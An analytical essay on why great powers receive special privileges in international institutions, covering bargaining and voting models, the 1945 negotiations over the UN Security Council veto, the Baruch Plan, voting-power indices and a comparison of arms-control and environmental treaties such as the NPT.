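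Krasner's argument assumes that states agree on which outcomes to avoid and can keep to whatever they choose. A limit on weapons is different because each side may gain by secretly breaking it, so monitoring matters as well as power. Krasner's four cases all come from communications, so they can't show how often power outweighs institutional design in other fields. The argument would also be circular if the only evidence that a state had more power were that it got what it wanted. That risk is smaller in communications than in many other fields, because researchers can count satellites and transmitters before the outcome is known.

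### Acting outside the Security Council

The outside option also matters after a state has joined. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, modelled bargaining between states with conflicting interests and veto power, one of which is a superpower that can also act outside the institution, alone or with an ally.

In an invented example, the possible outcomes range from 0, no action against some government, to 10, the full intervention that the superpower wants. Another veto holder prefers 2, and each state loses one point for every step between the outcome and its preference. If the superpower cannot act alone, the other state will veto anything above 4, because at 4 it loses two points, the same as if nothing is done.

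Now suppose the superpower could achieve 9 by acting alone, at a loss to itself of 3. Its total loss would be 4, so it will reject any agreement below 6. The other state would lose 7 if the superpower acted alone, so it will accept any agreement up to 9. Both prefer an agreement between 6 and 9 to unilateral action. Without the threat of that action, the other state would have vetoed every agreement in this range.

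Voeten's results follow this pattern. The superpower's ability to act without an agreement helps it get agreements that would otherwise be vetoed, but they are usually not its ideal outcome. Uncertainty can prevent a deal. If the other state thinks the superpower is bluffing, it may refuse to go above 4, and the superpower then acts alone, even though both would have done better in the example by agreeing on 7.

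Every state in Voeten's model has a veto, so the superpower's advantage comes from its ability to act without the Council. This suggests that a formal privilege may be worth more to the second or third strongest state than to the strongest, which can get much of what it wants anyway. It also suggests that a veto gives weak protection against a state willing to ignore it. But Voeten took the Council's voting rules as given, so the model doesn't show whether the superpower would have joined without a veto. Its logic would also change if a second superpower could respond with action of its own.

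In *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), Thompson offered a rival explanation of why strong states bring their plans to the Council. Thompson argued that when an institution whose members have varied and representative preferences approves the use of force, foreign governments and their publics learn something about the likely consequences and the intentions of the state using force, and are then more willing to support that state. If this is right, a great power has a reason not to take too much control of the institution, because approval from a body it dominated would carry little information.

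### Voting rules that members will obey

A state that loses a vote must still decide whether to carry out the decision. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003 working paper; published version 2006), Maggi and Morelli asked which voting rule is best when nobody can force the losers to comply.

In Maggi and Morelli's basic model, a group of states repeatedly votes on whether to take a collective action that works only if every member takes part. All members receive the same benefit, but the burden of acting is smaller than the benefit for some and larger for others, and each state knows only its own burden. Before an issue arises, no state knows which of these groups it will be in. Maggi and Morelli call this a veil of ignorance, and it makes the members equal in advance.

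Suppose there are five states, the benefit is 10, and the cost is either 4 or 18. A state in favour gains 6 from action and a state against it loses 8. If three are in favour, the group gains 18 − 16 = 2, so it should act. If only two are, it loses 12. The general formula for the share of members that should be enough to approve an action is

(high cost − benefit) ÷ (high cost − low cost)

which here is 8/14, or 57 percent. With five members, that means three votes.

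If an outside authority enforced decisions, this majority rule would be best. Without one, a member that loses the vote can save itself 8 by refusing to take part. Maggi and Morelli assume that cooperation then ends for good, so the member complies only if it values future cooperation at 8 or more. Suppose each state has an 80 percent chance of favouring any given action, independently of the others. Majority rule is then worth about 3.4 per decision to each member, and unanimity about 2.0. Let d be the weight that a government gives to the next decision compared with the present one. The losers comply with majority rule if

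8 ≤ 3.4 × d/(1 − d)

which requires d to be at least about 0.70. Below that, the best rule is unanimity, because no state ever has to act against its interest.

A rule between majority and unanimity doesn't help. If decisions required four votes out of five, states would be outvoted less often, but an outvoted state would still save 8 by defecting. Paying outvoted states lets majority rule survive with a slightly lower d. But members may refuse to pay, and states that favour an action may vote against it in the hope of being paid. If governments care little enough about the future, unanimity is still the best they can do.

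The model implies that majority rule suits organisations that decide often and whose member governments are stable and tend to agree. It also explains why the European Union decides many technical matters by majority but has kept unanimity for sensitive areas such as foreign policy, where a losing state has more to gain by defecting.

This supports vetoes, but equal ones, since unanimity gives every member a veto. Maggi and Morelli also found that the best equal rule can survive with less patient governments than any unequal rule can. Suppose one of the five states decides everything. Each of the other four expects only about 2.6 per decision, which is still more than nothing, so they would join. But they would comply only if d were at least about 0.76. With d between 0.70 and 0.76, equal voting would work, but under a dictator the other four would join and then not comply. This result matches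 the view of the lawyers who expect privilege to weaken compliance, and it doesn't require any assumption about resentment.

The result depends on members starting out as equals, but great powers are stronger than other members. Maggi and Morelli considered this in their closing remarks. A powerful country has less to lose if the organisation breaks up, so the threat of a breakup restrains it less. Their intuition, which they did not prove, was that in some intermediate cases the best workable rule would give a veto only to the more powerful members. They also suggested that members could expel a defector and carry on, but that threat is not credible against a state whose absence would make the regime fail.

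### Vetoes for the reluctant

Unanimity becomes impractical as an organisation grows. If each state has an 80 percent chance of supporting a proposal, five members all agree about a third of the time and twenty about 1 percent of the time. A large regime with weak enforcement therefore has a reason to give vetoes to fewer states. In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) instead recommend majority rule combined with a veto, which lets members who are only mildly opposed vote no without blocking the proposal.

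*Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power*, by Antonin Macé and Rafael Treibich, models cooperation among unequal states. If decisions are enforceable but membership is voluntary, the best rule gives extra votes to the states with the least incentive to cooperate. If decisions are not enforceable, some states may need a veto. According to a summary by the Aix-Marseille School of Economics (AMSE 2019), states that will never carry out a decision against their interests get a veto, those that might not comply get extra weight, and those that will comply anyway get only the votes that would be best if every state were committed to complying.

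This comes close to proving the realist claim about control, except that the privilege goes to reluctant states, which need not be strong. When states differ only in population, the model justifies a minimum representation for the smaller ones. Under this logic, a great power has a case for special rights only while its outside option is better than other states'. The model also justifies control over decisions but not exemption from them.

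Caro-Burnett's model produces an arrangement even closer to the Security Council. The states are unequal and cannot make payments, and for a wide range of discount factors the best rule gives voting power to a changing subset of members, much as elected states rotate through the Council. However, the model largely assumes the founders' advantage. It divides states into founders, whose welfare counts and who lose relatively more by obeying unwelcome decisions, and others, whose welfare has no weight. The more interesting result is that the others still receive some voting power, because the organisation needs them to comply.

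A veto can also greatly reduce what the other members get. In Eyal Winter's *Voting and vetoing* (1996), a committee bargains over how to share the benefits of its decisions, and in equilibrium the members without a veto get nothing. Anyone who could get more than nothing elsewhere would refuse to join such a committee without a veto. Winter examined reducing the veto holders' power by setting a deadline for negotiations or adding more members without a veto. The result is this severe because the committee has benefits to divide. A veto over new restrictions, like the one in the earlier example, doesn't let its holder take what the others already have.

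### Costs that only the great power knows

In the worked example, everyone knew that the great power would get −4 under equal rules. In practice, it knows its own costs better than the others do and has reason to overstate them. Suppose its real cost is 9. Equal rules would then give it 10 − 9 = 1, and it would join without any concession. But if it convinced the others that its cost was 14, it could collect payments of 5 and end up with 6.

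If the smaller states think there is an even chance that the great power is bluffing, they should concede. Refusing gives each of them 3 if it is bluffing and 0 if it isn't, an average of 1.5, while conceding gives them 2 for certain. If they put the chance of a bluff at 70 percent, refusing is worth 2.1 and they should refuse, though they will then sometimes lose a regime that all six states wanted. Because smaller states sometimes concede to a bluff, a great power's statements during the talks are weak evidence that it would have stayed out on equal terms.

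The models also share a bias toward treating political institutions as solutions to shared problems. Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), complained that rational-choice theory had this bias and had pushed power to the margins, although institutions such as tariffs and quotas benefit some people and harm others. Maggi and Morelli, for instance, look for the voting rule that gives members the highest common welfare. States writing a charter need not choose that rule, and a great power among them might prefer one that leaves the group worse off and itself better off. A model of the best workable rule can therefore explain why a veto might be useful without explaining why a particular charter contains one.

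These models also don't provide a value for the cost of subordination, on which much of the worked example depended. A cost of 0.1 hardly matters, while a cost of 2 destroys the privileged regime even when the smaller states have no alternative. The smaller states have as much reason to exaggerate this cost as the great power has to exaggerate the burden of equal rules.

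## The negotiating record: the Security Council veto and the Baruch Plan

During negotiations, outsiders can only guess whether a great power would really refuse to join on equal terms, but archives and memoirs make this easier to judge afterwards. In 1945 the governments that sponsored the United Nations (UN) told the other founding members that there would be no organisation unless the permanent members of its Security Council had a veto. A year later the United States proposed an atomic energy agency in which no state could veto the punishment of violators, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal.

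### From Dumbarton Oaks to Yalta

In December 1943 Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, sent President Roosevelt a plan with two possible rules for decisions on the use of force: a three-quarters majority, or the agreement of all the permanent members (then four, without France). Under either rule, a party to the dispute would abstain. The British and Chinese also wanted parties to abstain, but the Soviet Union did not. James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, argues that historians have often misread this quarrel. The leaders of all four powers wanted a veto, but disagreed about whether a state could use it in a dispute to which it was a party.

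The dispute deadlocked the talks at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, in the autumn of 1944, and the published proposals left the voting procedure open. The Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, insisted on a veto without exceptions. His government had reason to, since the League of Nations had expelled it over its attack on Finland and it could expect few supporters on the new Council. The United States and Britain expected to win most votes there, so a duty to abstain would do them little harm. American officials also feared that small states would abandon an organisation in which a great power could block action against itself. But in January 1945 Roosevelt worried about what would happen if a dispute between the United States and Mexico reached the Council and the United States could not vote.

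Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the matter at Yalta in February 1945. Pérez Gil (2026), in *The basis of the veto power in the UN Security Council*, quotes minutes in which Stalin calls it ridiculous that Albania should have an equal vote with the three powers that had won the war. Churchill sided with Stalin against his own foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, who thought the British public would not support such a rule. The compromise, known as the Yalta formula, had three parts:

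- Any seven of the Council's eleven members could decide procedural matters.
- All other decisions needed seven votes, including those of every permanent member.
- A party to a dispute, even a permanent member, had to abstain when the Council voted on settling it peacefully.

A permanent member could not block a recommendation that it settle a dispute, but it could veto sanctions or military action against itself. This privilege of control therefore came close to an exemption from enforcement.

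### The smaller states at San Francisco

The founding conference opened in San Francisco on 25 April 1945. *The Yalta Voting Formula* (Wilcox, 1945) reports that the committee debates on the veto became so heated that delegates called the meeting room "Madison Square Garden". On 17 May New Zealand complained that the voting formula was unclear and asked the sponsors which decisions the veto covered. Only Britain replied. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (Forde and Evatt, 1945), a cable from the Australian delegation, reported British delegate Alexander Cadogan's personal opinion that the veto would not block an investigation of a dispute. On 22 May the smaller states submitted 23 questions. In question 19, they asked who would decide whether a matter was procedural.

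The sponsors took more than two weeks to answer, partly because they disagreed among themselves. On 1 June the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, announced that the Council would need unanimity even to discuss a dispute. Harry Hopkins, President Truman's envoy, was already in Moscow and raised the issue with Stalin on 6 June. Stalin called it insignificant and accepted the American position.

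Two days later the four sponsors (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) issued a joint statement, which France also endorsed. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a survey of the Council's early voting practice, reprints it in full. The sponsors pointed out that the veto was not a new right, because permanent members of the League's Council had always had one. The five could not act alone, because they needed at least two elected members to vote with them. The sponsors also argued that governments with the main responsibility for keeping the peace could not be expected to act on a decision they had opposed.

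That argument justifies a veto over the use of force. The sponsors extended the veto to peaceful settlement by citing a "chain of events" in which an investigation might lead to recommendations, and these might eventually require the Council to use force. They concluded that the veto had to apply from the investigation onwards. This contradicted what Cadogan had told the committee in May. The argument is also weak, because a permanent member could let an investigation go ahead and still veto force later. The sponsors replied that once the chain had begun, the Council could withdraw only at the risk of failing in its responsibilities.

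Their answer to Question 19 extended the veto further, to decisions about whether a disputed matter was procedural. A permanent member could therefore veto a decision to treat a proposal as procedural and then veto the proposal itself, a manoeuvre known as the double veto.

Herbert Vere Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led the opposition. He accepted a veto "in a shooting-match", since the great powers would do the shooting, but not in "a talking match". His amendment would have removed the veto from conciliation. Minutes after the vote, Evatt (1945) reported in a cable, *Evatt to Chifley*, that the amendment had lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions and five delegations absent. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba had supported it. Belgium, Canada and India had abstained, although Evatt said they had declared support for Australia's general position. He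 called the result "remarkable evidence of general approval", but this overstated his support, because the conference required a two-thirds majority on matters of substance and he would have had only 25 of 45 votes even if all 15 abstainers had joined him.

The committee then approved the Yalta formula by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. Colombia and Cuba voted against it. Here the abstainers could have changed the result. If all of them had voted no, the formula would have received 30 of 47 votes, just short of two thirds.

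### A true limit or a bargaining position

Truman wrote in his memoirs that all the American experts had favoured the veto and that without it "no arrangement would have passed the Senate". Wilcox, an adviser to the American delegation, wrote that the leaders of the five powers had presented a plain choice between a Charter with the veto and no Charter. Senator Tom Connally, one of the American delegates, made the same point by tearing up a copy of the draft in front of the committee. All three men were on the side that wanted the veto. A 1946 pamphlet from the American Historical Association also doubted that the American public would have supported ratification if the Council could impose sanctions on the United States against its will.

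The claim treats five states as one, though they differed in their demands and in their power to wreck the conference. France had signalled before the conference that it would not take a permanent seat, but according to James it changed its mind once it accepted that others would have a veto. China was weak and owed its seat largely to American support. The British government was divided. None of the three would likely have stopped the UN from forming because it lacked a veto of its own.

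The Soviet case is the most convincing. Soviet officials demanded a veto in private as well as in public, and they had good reason to expect to be outvoted. But the scope of the veto was negotiable. They agreed that a party to a dispute would abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, and they later gave up their demand for a veto over discussion. Edward Stettinius, who led the American delegation, believed the conference would have failed if Stalin had backed Molotov on discussion, but Stalin conceded the point in a single conversation.

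The evidence is weaker for the United States. James thinks it might have accepted a Charter without a veto if decisions required a large majority in a Council full of its friends, much as one of Hull's alternatives had proposed. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2, so defeating it would have required 29 supporters to switch sides. That many might have switched if there had been no veto, but the vote does not show that they would have. The veto was also not the only protection against being forced to fight. The Nation's *San Francisco Conference*, an account written at the time, pointed out that members would supply forces only under special agreements still to be negotiated with the Council.

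James argues that the number, holders and scope of the vetoes could all have been different. Stalin would have preferred two holders, and Roosevelt for a time wanted Brazil as a sixth. James still thinks at least three vetoes were needed, for the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and sees "no easy alternative to some form of veto" in a security organisation of unequal states. Köchler (1991), in *The Voting Procedure in the United Nations Security Council*, calls for abolishing the veto but accepts that the great powers would not have founded the UN without it.

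The Soviet Union, and perhaps the United States, would therefore probably not have joined the UN without a veto over the use of force against themselves. Much of the rest of the veto's scope looks like the result of hard bargaining. *Majority Rule vs. Great Power Agreement in the United Nations* (1955) gives an example from the conference's last weeks. One committee had voted 30 to 0 that any seven Council members could nominate the secretary-general. On 14 June the committee on Council voting declared that decision void and made the choice subject to the veto. About a quarter of all vetoes since then have concerned the admission of new members, but a great power would probably have joined the UN even without the power to block applicants such as Mongolia.

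### The League of Nations

The sponsors were right that the veto was not new. The League's unanimity rule gave one to every member of its Council, which had fifteen members by 1936. President Wilson's negotiators had adopted the rule partly to avoid opposition in the American Senate, but the United States never joined the League.

The senators' main objection was to Article X of the League's Covenant, which committed members to preserve one another's territory and independence against attack. A veto over the Council's decisions gave no protection from a duty already in the treaty. Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the opposition, argued that Article X would take away Congress's power to declare war. Many Republicans would have accepted the Covenant with reservations protecting that power, but Wilson refused them. In March 1920 a version with reservations got 49 votes to 35, seven short of the two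 thirds it needed.

This result counts against the idea that a veto is enough to bring a great power in. It gives some support to the stronger realist claim that great powers want exemption, since the senators wanted to be free of an obligation. The reservations would have left each decision about war to Congress without giving the United States any more power over other members. The comparison with 1945 is imperfect because the veto, which may have helped in the Senate, was only one of several changes. By then the country had fought a second world war, Roosevelt had put leading Republicans in the delegation, and the Charter contained no guarantee like Article X.

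The League also shows that veto holders may leave. In October 1931 Japan blocked a Council resolution calling on it to withdraw its troops in Manchuria. The League then handled the dispute under another article that did not count the parties' votes, and its Assembly condemned Japan's conduct in February 1933. Japan announced its withdrawal the next month. Germany left the same year and Italy in 1937. A realist could say that Japan left once its veto no longer protected it. But Germany and Italy also had vetoes and still found more to gain by leaving.

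### Why the smaller states consented

Fifteen delegations abstained on the Yalta formula when they could have defeated it. The Nation thought that, at the decisive moments, the smaller states had to choose between formal prestige and real security, and chose security. Their alternative to the formula was poor. When a delegate pressed him, Connally blurted out that the United States could simply make an alliance with Britain and Russia "and be done with it". Small states would have had no say in such an alliance.

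Ian Hurd, a political scientist at Northwestern University, gave a different explanation in *After Anarchy* (2007). He was struck by how hard the great powers worked to persuade states they could have ignored. For nine weeks, delegates from small countries made speeches, proposed amendments and demanded written explanations, while the central terms of the veto hardly changed. Hurd argued that this procedure helped make the result legitimate. States that had taken part in a proper debate were more willing to accept a Council they had failed to change, and the Council's later authority depended partly on that acceptance. This is close to the lawyers' view that fair procedure brings compliance, except that here the procedure helped win consent for an unequal rule.

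Both explanations fit the votes, and the delegates' statements are mixed. Charles Malik of Lebanon complained in his diary of "unreality and play and sham". According to a summary in the conference records, the Mexican delegate said that the new order would stamp out the mice and leave the lions unrestrained. But the debate was also useful, because the questionnaire exposed the Soviet claim to a veto over discussion, a claim Stalin then dropped.

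Many of the smaller states that joined the organisation despite the veto soon renewed their objections and spent years trying to weaken it. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home on 13 December 1946 that the General Assembly had adopted Australia's resolution on the veto by 36 votes to 6, with eleven abstentions. The resolution asked the permanent members not to let their voting privilege obstruct the Council. In 1949 the Assembly went further and listed decisions that it thought the Council should treat as procedural. It also asked the five permanent members to agree among themselves on when to use the veto, but by October they had failed to agree, and the other four blamed the Soviet Union.

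### How much voting power the veto gives

The Shapley–Shubik index, which two American game theorists published in 1954, measures the inequality. Suppose the members of a committee declare their support for a proposal one at a time, in random order. At some point one member's vote turns a losing group into a winning one. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which it casts that deciding vote.

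Today's Council has five permanent and ten elected members, and a substantive decision needs nine votes, including all five permanent ones. An elected member casts the deciding vote only if it comes ninth and all five permanent members are among the eight before it. It has a 1 in 15 chance of coming ninth. There are 3,003 possible groups of eight that could precede it, and 84 of them include all five permanent members. Its index is therefore

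(1/15) × (84/3,003) ≈ 0.0019

The ten elected members together have about 0.019. The five permanent members share the remaining 0.981 equally, so each has about 0.196, roughly 105 times as much as an elected member.

The same method can compare other rules, including Evatt's suggestion that it should take three vetoes to defeat a proposal.

| Rule | Each permanent member | Each elected member |
|---|---|---|
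| League Council in 1936: unanimity of 15 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Security Council in 1945: 7 of 11, any permanent member can block | 0.197 | 0.0022 |
| Evatt's suggestion: 7 of 11, three permanent members needed to block | 0.119 | 0.067 |
| Security Council today: 9 of 15, any permanent member can block | 0.196 | 0.0019 |

Under Evatt's rule, a permanent member would have had less than twice the power of an elected one. Expanding the Council from 11 to 15 members in 1965 barely changed the distribution of power. The index also shows how much power elected members lost in the move from the League, where each had a veto. But a veto is worth little in a body that can rarely act, so elected members may have been better off with less power on a more effective Council.

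The index leaves out most of the politics. It treats every order of voting as equally likely, but Council members vote in blocs. The United States cast no vetoes until 1970 because a friendly majority voted its way, yet it had the same index as the Soviet Union, which vetoed often. Britain and France still have the same index as the United States and Russia, though neither has cast a veto since 1989. The index also ignores what a state can do without the Council's approval, and that in practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution.

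It also does not distinguish the power to block a decision from the power to get one passed. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, describes two votes on 30 October 2026. Russia vetoed an American draft that supported Morocco's claim to the territory and would have ended the UN peacekeeping mission there. Russia's own draft, which would have extended the mission for a year, then received three votes in favour and one against, with eleven abstentions. It fell short of the nine votes it needed, so the United States did not need to use its veto. Neither power got what it wanted, and the mission's mandate expired the next day.

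### What the veto bought and what it cost

None of the five permanent members has left the UN. The Soviet Union had the best reason to leave in the early years, when it was usually outvoted. In 1950 it boycotted the Security Council because the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held China's seat, and while it was absent the Council approved military help for South Korea. *The UN after 75* (Falk, 2021) points out that the Soviet Union responded by returning to its seat and did not threaten to withdraw. Falk suspects that without a veto the UN might have become a Western alliance or lost members as the League of Nations did.

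It is reasonable to guess that the veto kept the great powers in the UN, but nearly all the states without a veto have stayed too. Indonesia announced its withdrawal in 1965 and came back the following year. At most, therefore, the veto can explain why the few states that could have left without serious harm to themselves did not.

Pérez Gil makes a much larger claim, that the veto has prevented a catastrophic war between the great powers for eighty-one years. Falk instead credits nuclear deterrence and the caution that came with it. The UN and the atomic bomb date from the same summer, so the absence of such a war does not show whether the veto or deterrence mattered more. The veto can keep the UN from going to war with a great power, but it does not stop two great powers from fighting each other.

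The veto's drawback is easier to see. The Council cannot act against a permanent member or a state that one of them protects. By 30 October 2026 the Soviet Union and Russia had cast 164 vetoes, the United States 95, Britain 32, China 23 and France 18. More than half of the American vetoes, 51, protected Israel. These figures leave out drafts that governments never put to a vote because they expected a veto.

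The duty to abstain has done little to limit the veto. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. Köchler explained in 1991 that the duty is weak because it covers only some decisions and a permanent member can deny that a matter is a "dispute" at all. All five permanent members must also ratify any amendment to the Charter, so other states cannot remove the veto without their consent.

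Other states have had to work around the veto. In November 1950 the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution, which the United States sponsored to get past Soviet vetoes. The resolution allows the Assembly, when the Council is deadlocked, to meet in emergency session and recommend collective measures, including force. The Assembly first met this way during the Suez crisis of 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed Council action over the attack on Egypt. It called for a ceasefire and created a UN force, and the two countries withdrew, though American financial pressure had much to do with it. States can ignore the Assembly's recommendations, so the procedure works best when another great power supports it.

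Since April 2022 the Assembly has also been required to hold a debate each time a permanent member casts a veto, though it has no power to reverse the veto. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 Russia and China blocked an extension of the mandate of the experts who monitored sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained. The Assembly took up the matter on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

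### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had fewer than a dozen. In March a group of American officials and scientists, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous atomic plant. Any country caught doing such work itself would reveal its intentions while others still had time to react. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the idea to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch added a demand for swift punishment. In his speech of 14 June, he said that no state should be able to use a Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment for developing or using atomic weapons, though the veto would remain for the Council's other business.

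Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would keep its bombs, and could make more, until the control system was working. It would then stop production, dispose of its stock and hand over its technical knowledge. The plan removed all five permanent members' veto over the enforcement of atomic controls, but it temporarily exempted the United States from the weapons ban and set no date for the exemption to end or for any of the stages.

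Gromyko answered five days later with a plan that suited his own government just as well. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have lost its monopoly before any inspector could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement, and in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's work.

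The Soviet refusal can be read as a response to unfair terms. The Soviet Union was to open its territory and give up its programme while the United States kept the bomb, trusting the Americans to disarm later. In July 1946 Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure others could not arm. Ending the veto on punishment also favoured the United States more than it appeared to, because the United States could expect a majority for its view of any alleged violation. The Soviet position showed some signs of flexibility late in 1946, when Molotov said that the veto would not apply to the daily work of inspectors, though he kept it for the Council's decisions on punishment.

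On the other reading, Stalin would have rejected any plan that stopped him from getting a bomb. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how Stalin ordered an all-out programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the commission voted. On this account, the complaints about the veto and the American stockpile helped justify a decision he had already made.

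The evidence about Stalin's intentions favors the second reading, but the first may still be right about the plan. Nobody offered him a version in which the United States stopped making bombs at the start, so we don't know how he would have responded to more equal terms. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the original American proposal, thought the argument over the veto was pointless because punishing a great power for building atomic weapons would mean war, and states would decide whether to fight regardless of the voting rules. He expected that demanding an end to the veto on punishments would ruin any chance of Soviet agreement.

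Britain's conduct suggests that even support for the plan meant little. It was among the ten that voted in favour, but nine days later a small group of its ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb.

The plan is also relevant to Truman's claim about the Senate. Less than a year after the San Francisco conference ended, his government offered to give up the veto on the gravest question the Council might face. But the United States alone had the bomb at the time and could count on a friendly majority, and the plan never reached the Senate.

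## Treaties with and without great-power privilege compared

The United Nations Charter and the Baruch Plan were negotiated only a year apart, so they cannot show how often great powers insist on privilege. Of nine other treaties signed between 1922 and 2010, three favour the strongest states, four set the same limits for every party, and two ease the burden on poorer countries. For the Washington treaty, the great powers are the states with the largest navies, and for Kyoto they are the largest emitters.

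| Treaty | Special terms | Great powers that joined | Purpose met? | Who left or stayed out, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Five states may keep nuclear weapons and can block amendments | United States, Soviet Union and Britain by 1970; China and France in 1992 | Mostly on the spread of weapons, not on disarmament | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined; North Korea left in 2003 and built weapons |
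| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Larger fleets for the United States and Britain | All five main naval powers | For battleships, until 1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934 because it wanted parity |
| Rome Statute (1998) | The Security Council can refer or suspend cases | Britain and France | Partly | The United States, Russia and China stay out to keep their nationals beyond the Court's reach |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | None of substance | All | Mostly | Egypt, Israel and North Korea are outside, mainly for security reasons |
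| INF Treaty (1987) | None | Both parties | Yes, for about 25 years | The United States left in 2019 over a Russian missile and China's freedom to build |
| New START (2010) | None | Both parties | Yes, while it lasted | Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired in 2026 |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | None | Britain and France | Partly | The United States, Russia and China refused; five European states left because of Russia |
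| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Ten-year delay for developing countries | All | Yes | Nobody |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | No emission limits for developing countries | The European Union, Japan and Russia with limits; China without | No | The United States never ratified; Canada left when it was missing its target |

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the closest thing to a test of the claim that great powers must be exempt. The text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states are exempt from the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, and each also has the privilege of being able to veto any amendment. In return for the other members renouncing nuclear weapons, every party promises to negotiate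 in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

France and China had tested their first bombs in 1960 and 1964, so both qualified for the exemption, but they stayed out for more than twenty years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, China called the treaty discriminatory, although the treaty favoured it. France said it would behave exactly as if it had joined. Other countries joined anyway, and VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020) counts 97 parties at the end of 1975 and 141 at the end of 1990. France's absence did little harm, since it had promised to comply, but China's may have mattered more. American intelligence concluded that China had helped Pakistan with its bomb design in the early 1980s.

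The superpowers gained a lot from the NPT and gave up very little. The Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.13* (2000) explains that the major nuclear powers were ready to negotiate by 1965 because they saw that their forces would lose value if many other states had the bomb. Most other members also wanted to keep their neighbours from getting the bomb, and the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology.

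In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, though nearly thirty could build them. NTI's *NPT Tutorial* argues that many more would have built them without the treaty. That is plausible, but American alliances and pressure also kept countries such as Taiwan from building a bomb. The treaty has done less for disarmament. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, largely because of cuts that Washington and Moscow negotiated with each other or made unilaterally. All five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty still have arsenals.

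The unequal rules weakened support for the NPT among second-tier states. India refused to join a treaty that classified states by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon before a cutoff date, and its officials later spoke of "nuclear apartheid". It tested a nuclear device in 1974. But India also had a nuclear-armed neighbour in China, and Pakistan and Israel had their own security reasons for staying out, so an equal treaty might not have won over any of the three. In 2008 the main exporting countries agreed to allow nuclear trade with India, which gave it much of what NPT members had received for renouncing the bomb, even though it was still outside the treaty.

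The members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty. Many non-nuclear states feared that an indefinite extension would let the five nuclear powers keep their weapons forever. They accepted the indefinite extension as part of a package that included a commitment to complete a ban on nuclear tests. States signed the test ban in 1996, but it is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. The extension cannot be undone, so the non-nuclear states have little left to bargain with.

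The eleventh NPT review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes all three deadlocks to regional disputes, this time over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

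The five states that hold the exemption protected it, although it was not the immediate cause of the failure. Flatoff and Kimball describe them working together, despite their quarrels, to remove specific disarmament commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was cut from the draft, including the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five afterwards that they were wrong to assume others would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

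North Korea is the only state to have left the NPT so far, but Iran may follow. RIA Novosti reported on 23 November, in *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026), that Iranian legislators had drafted several bills for withdrawal and were waiting for the leadership to decide. Two nuclear-armed states have attacked Iran, which gives it an obvious reason to want a deterrent, whether or not it thinks the treaty is unfair.

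The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted for in 2017, bans nuclear weapons equally for every party. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. This is the best evidence that the great powers require an exemption for nuclear weapons. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because five of the nine could reject the ban and keep the better terms they already had under the NPT.

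### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. The limits they agreed, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed 525,000 tons of capital ships each to the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 to Japan, and 175,000 each to France and Italy. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3. The limits applied to all five powers. The two strongest navies had the privilege of a higher ceiling, but they still had to scrap ships and had no special vote.

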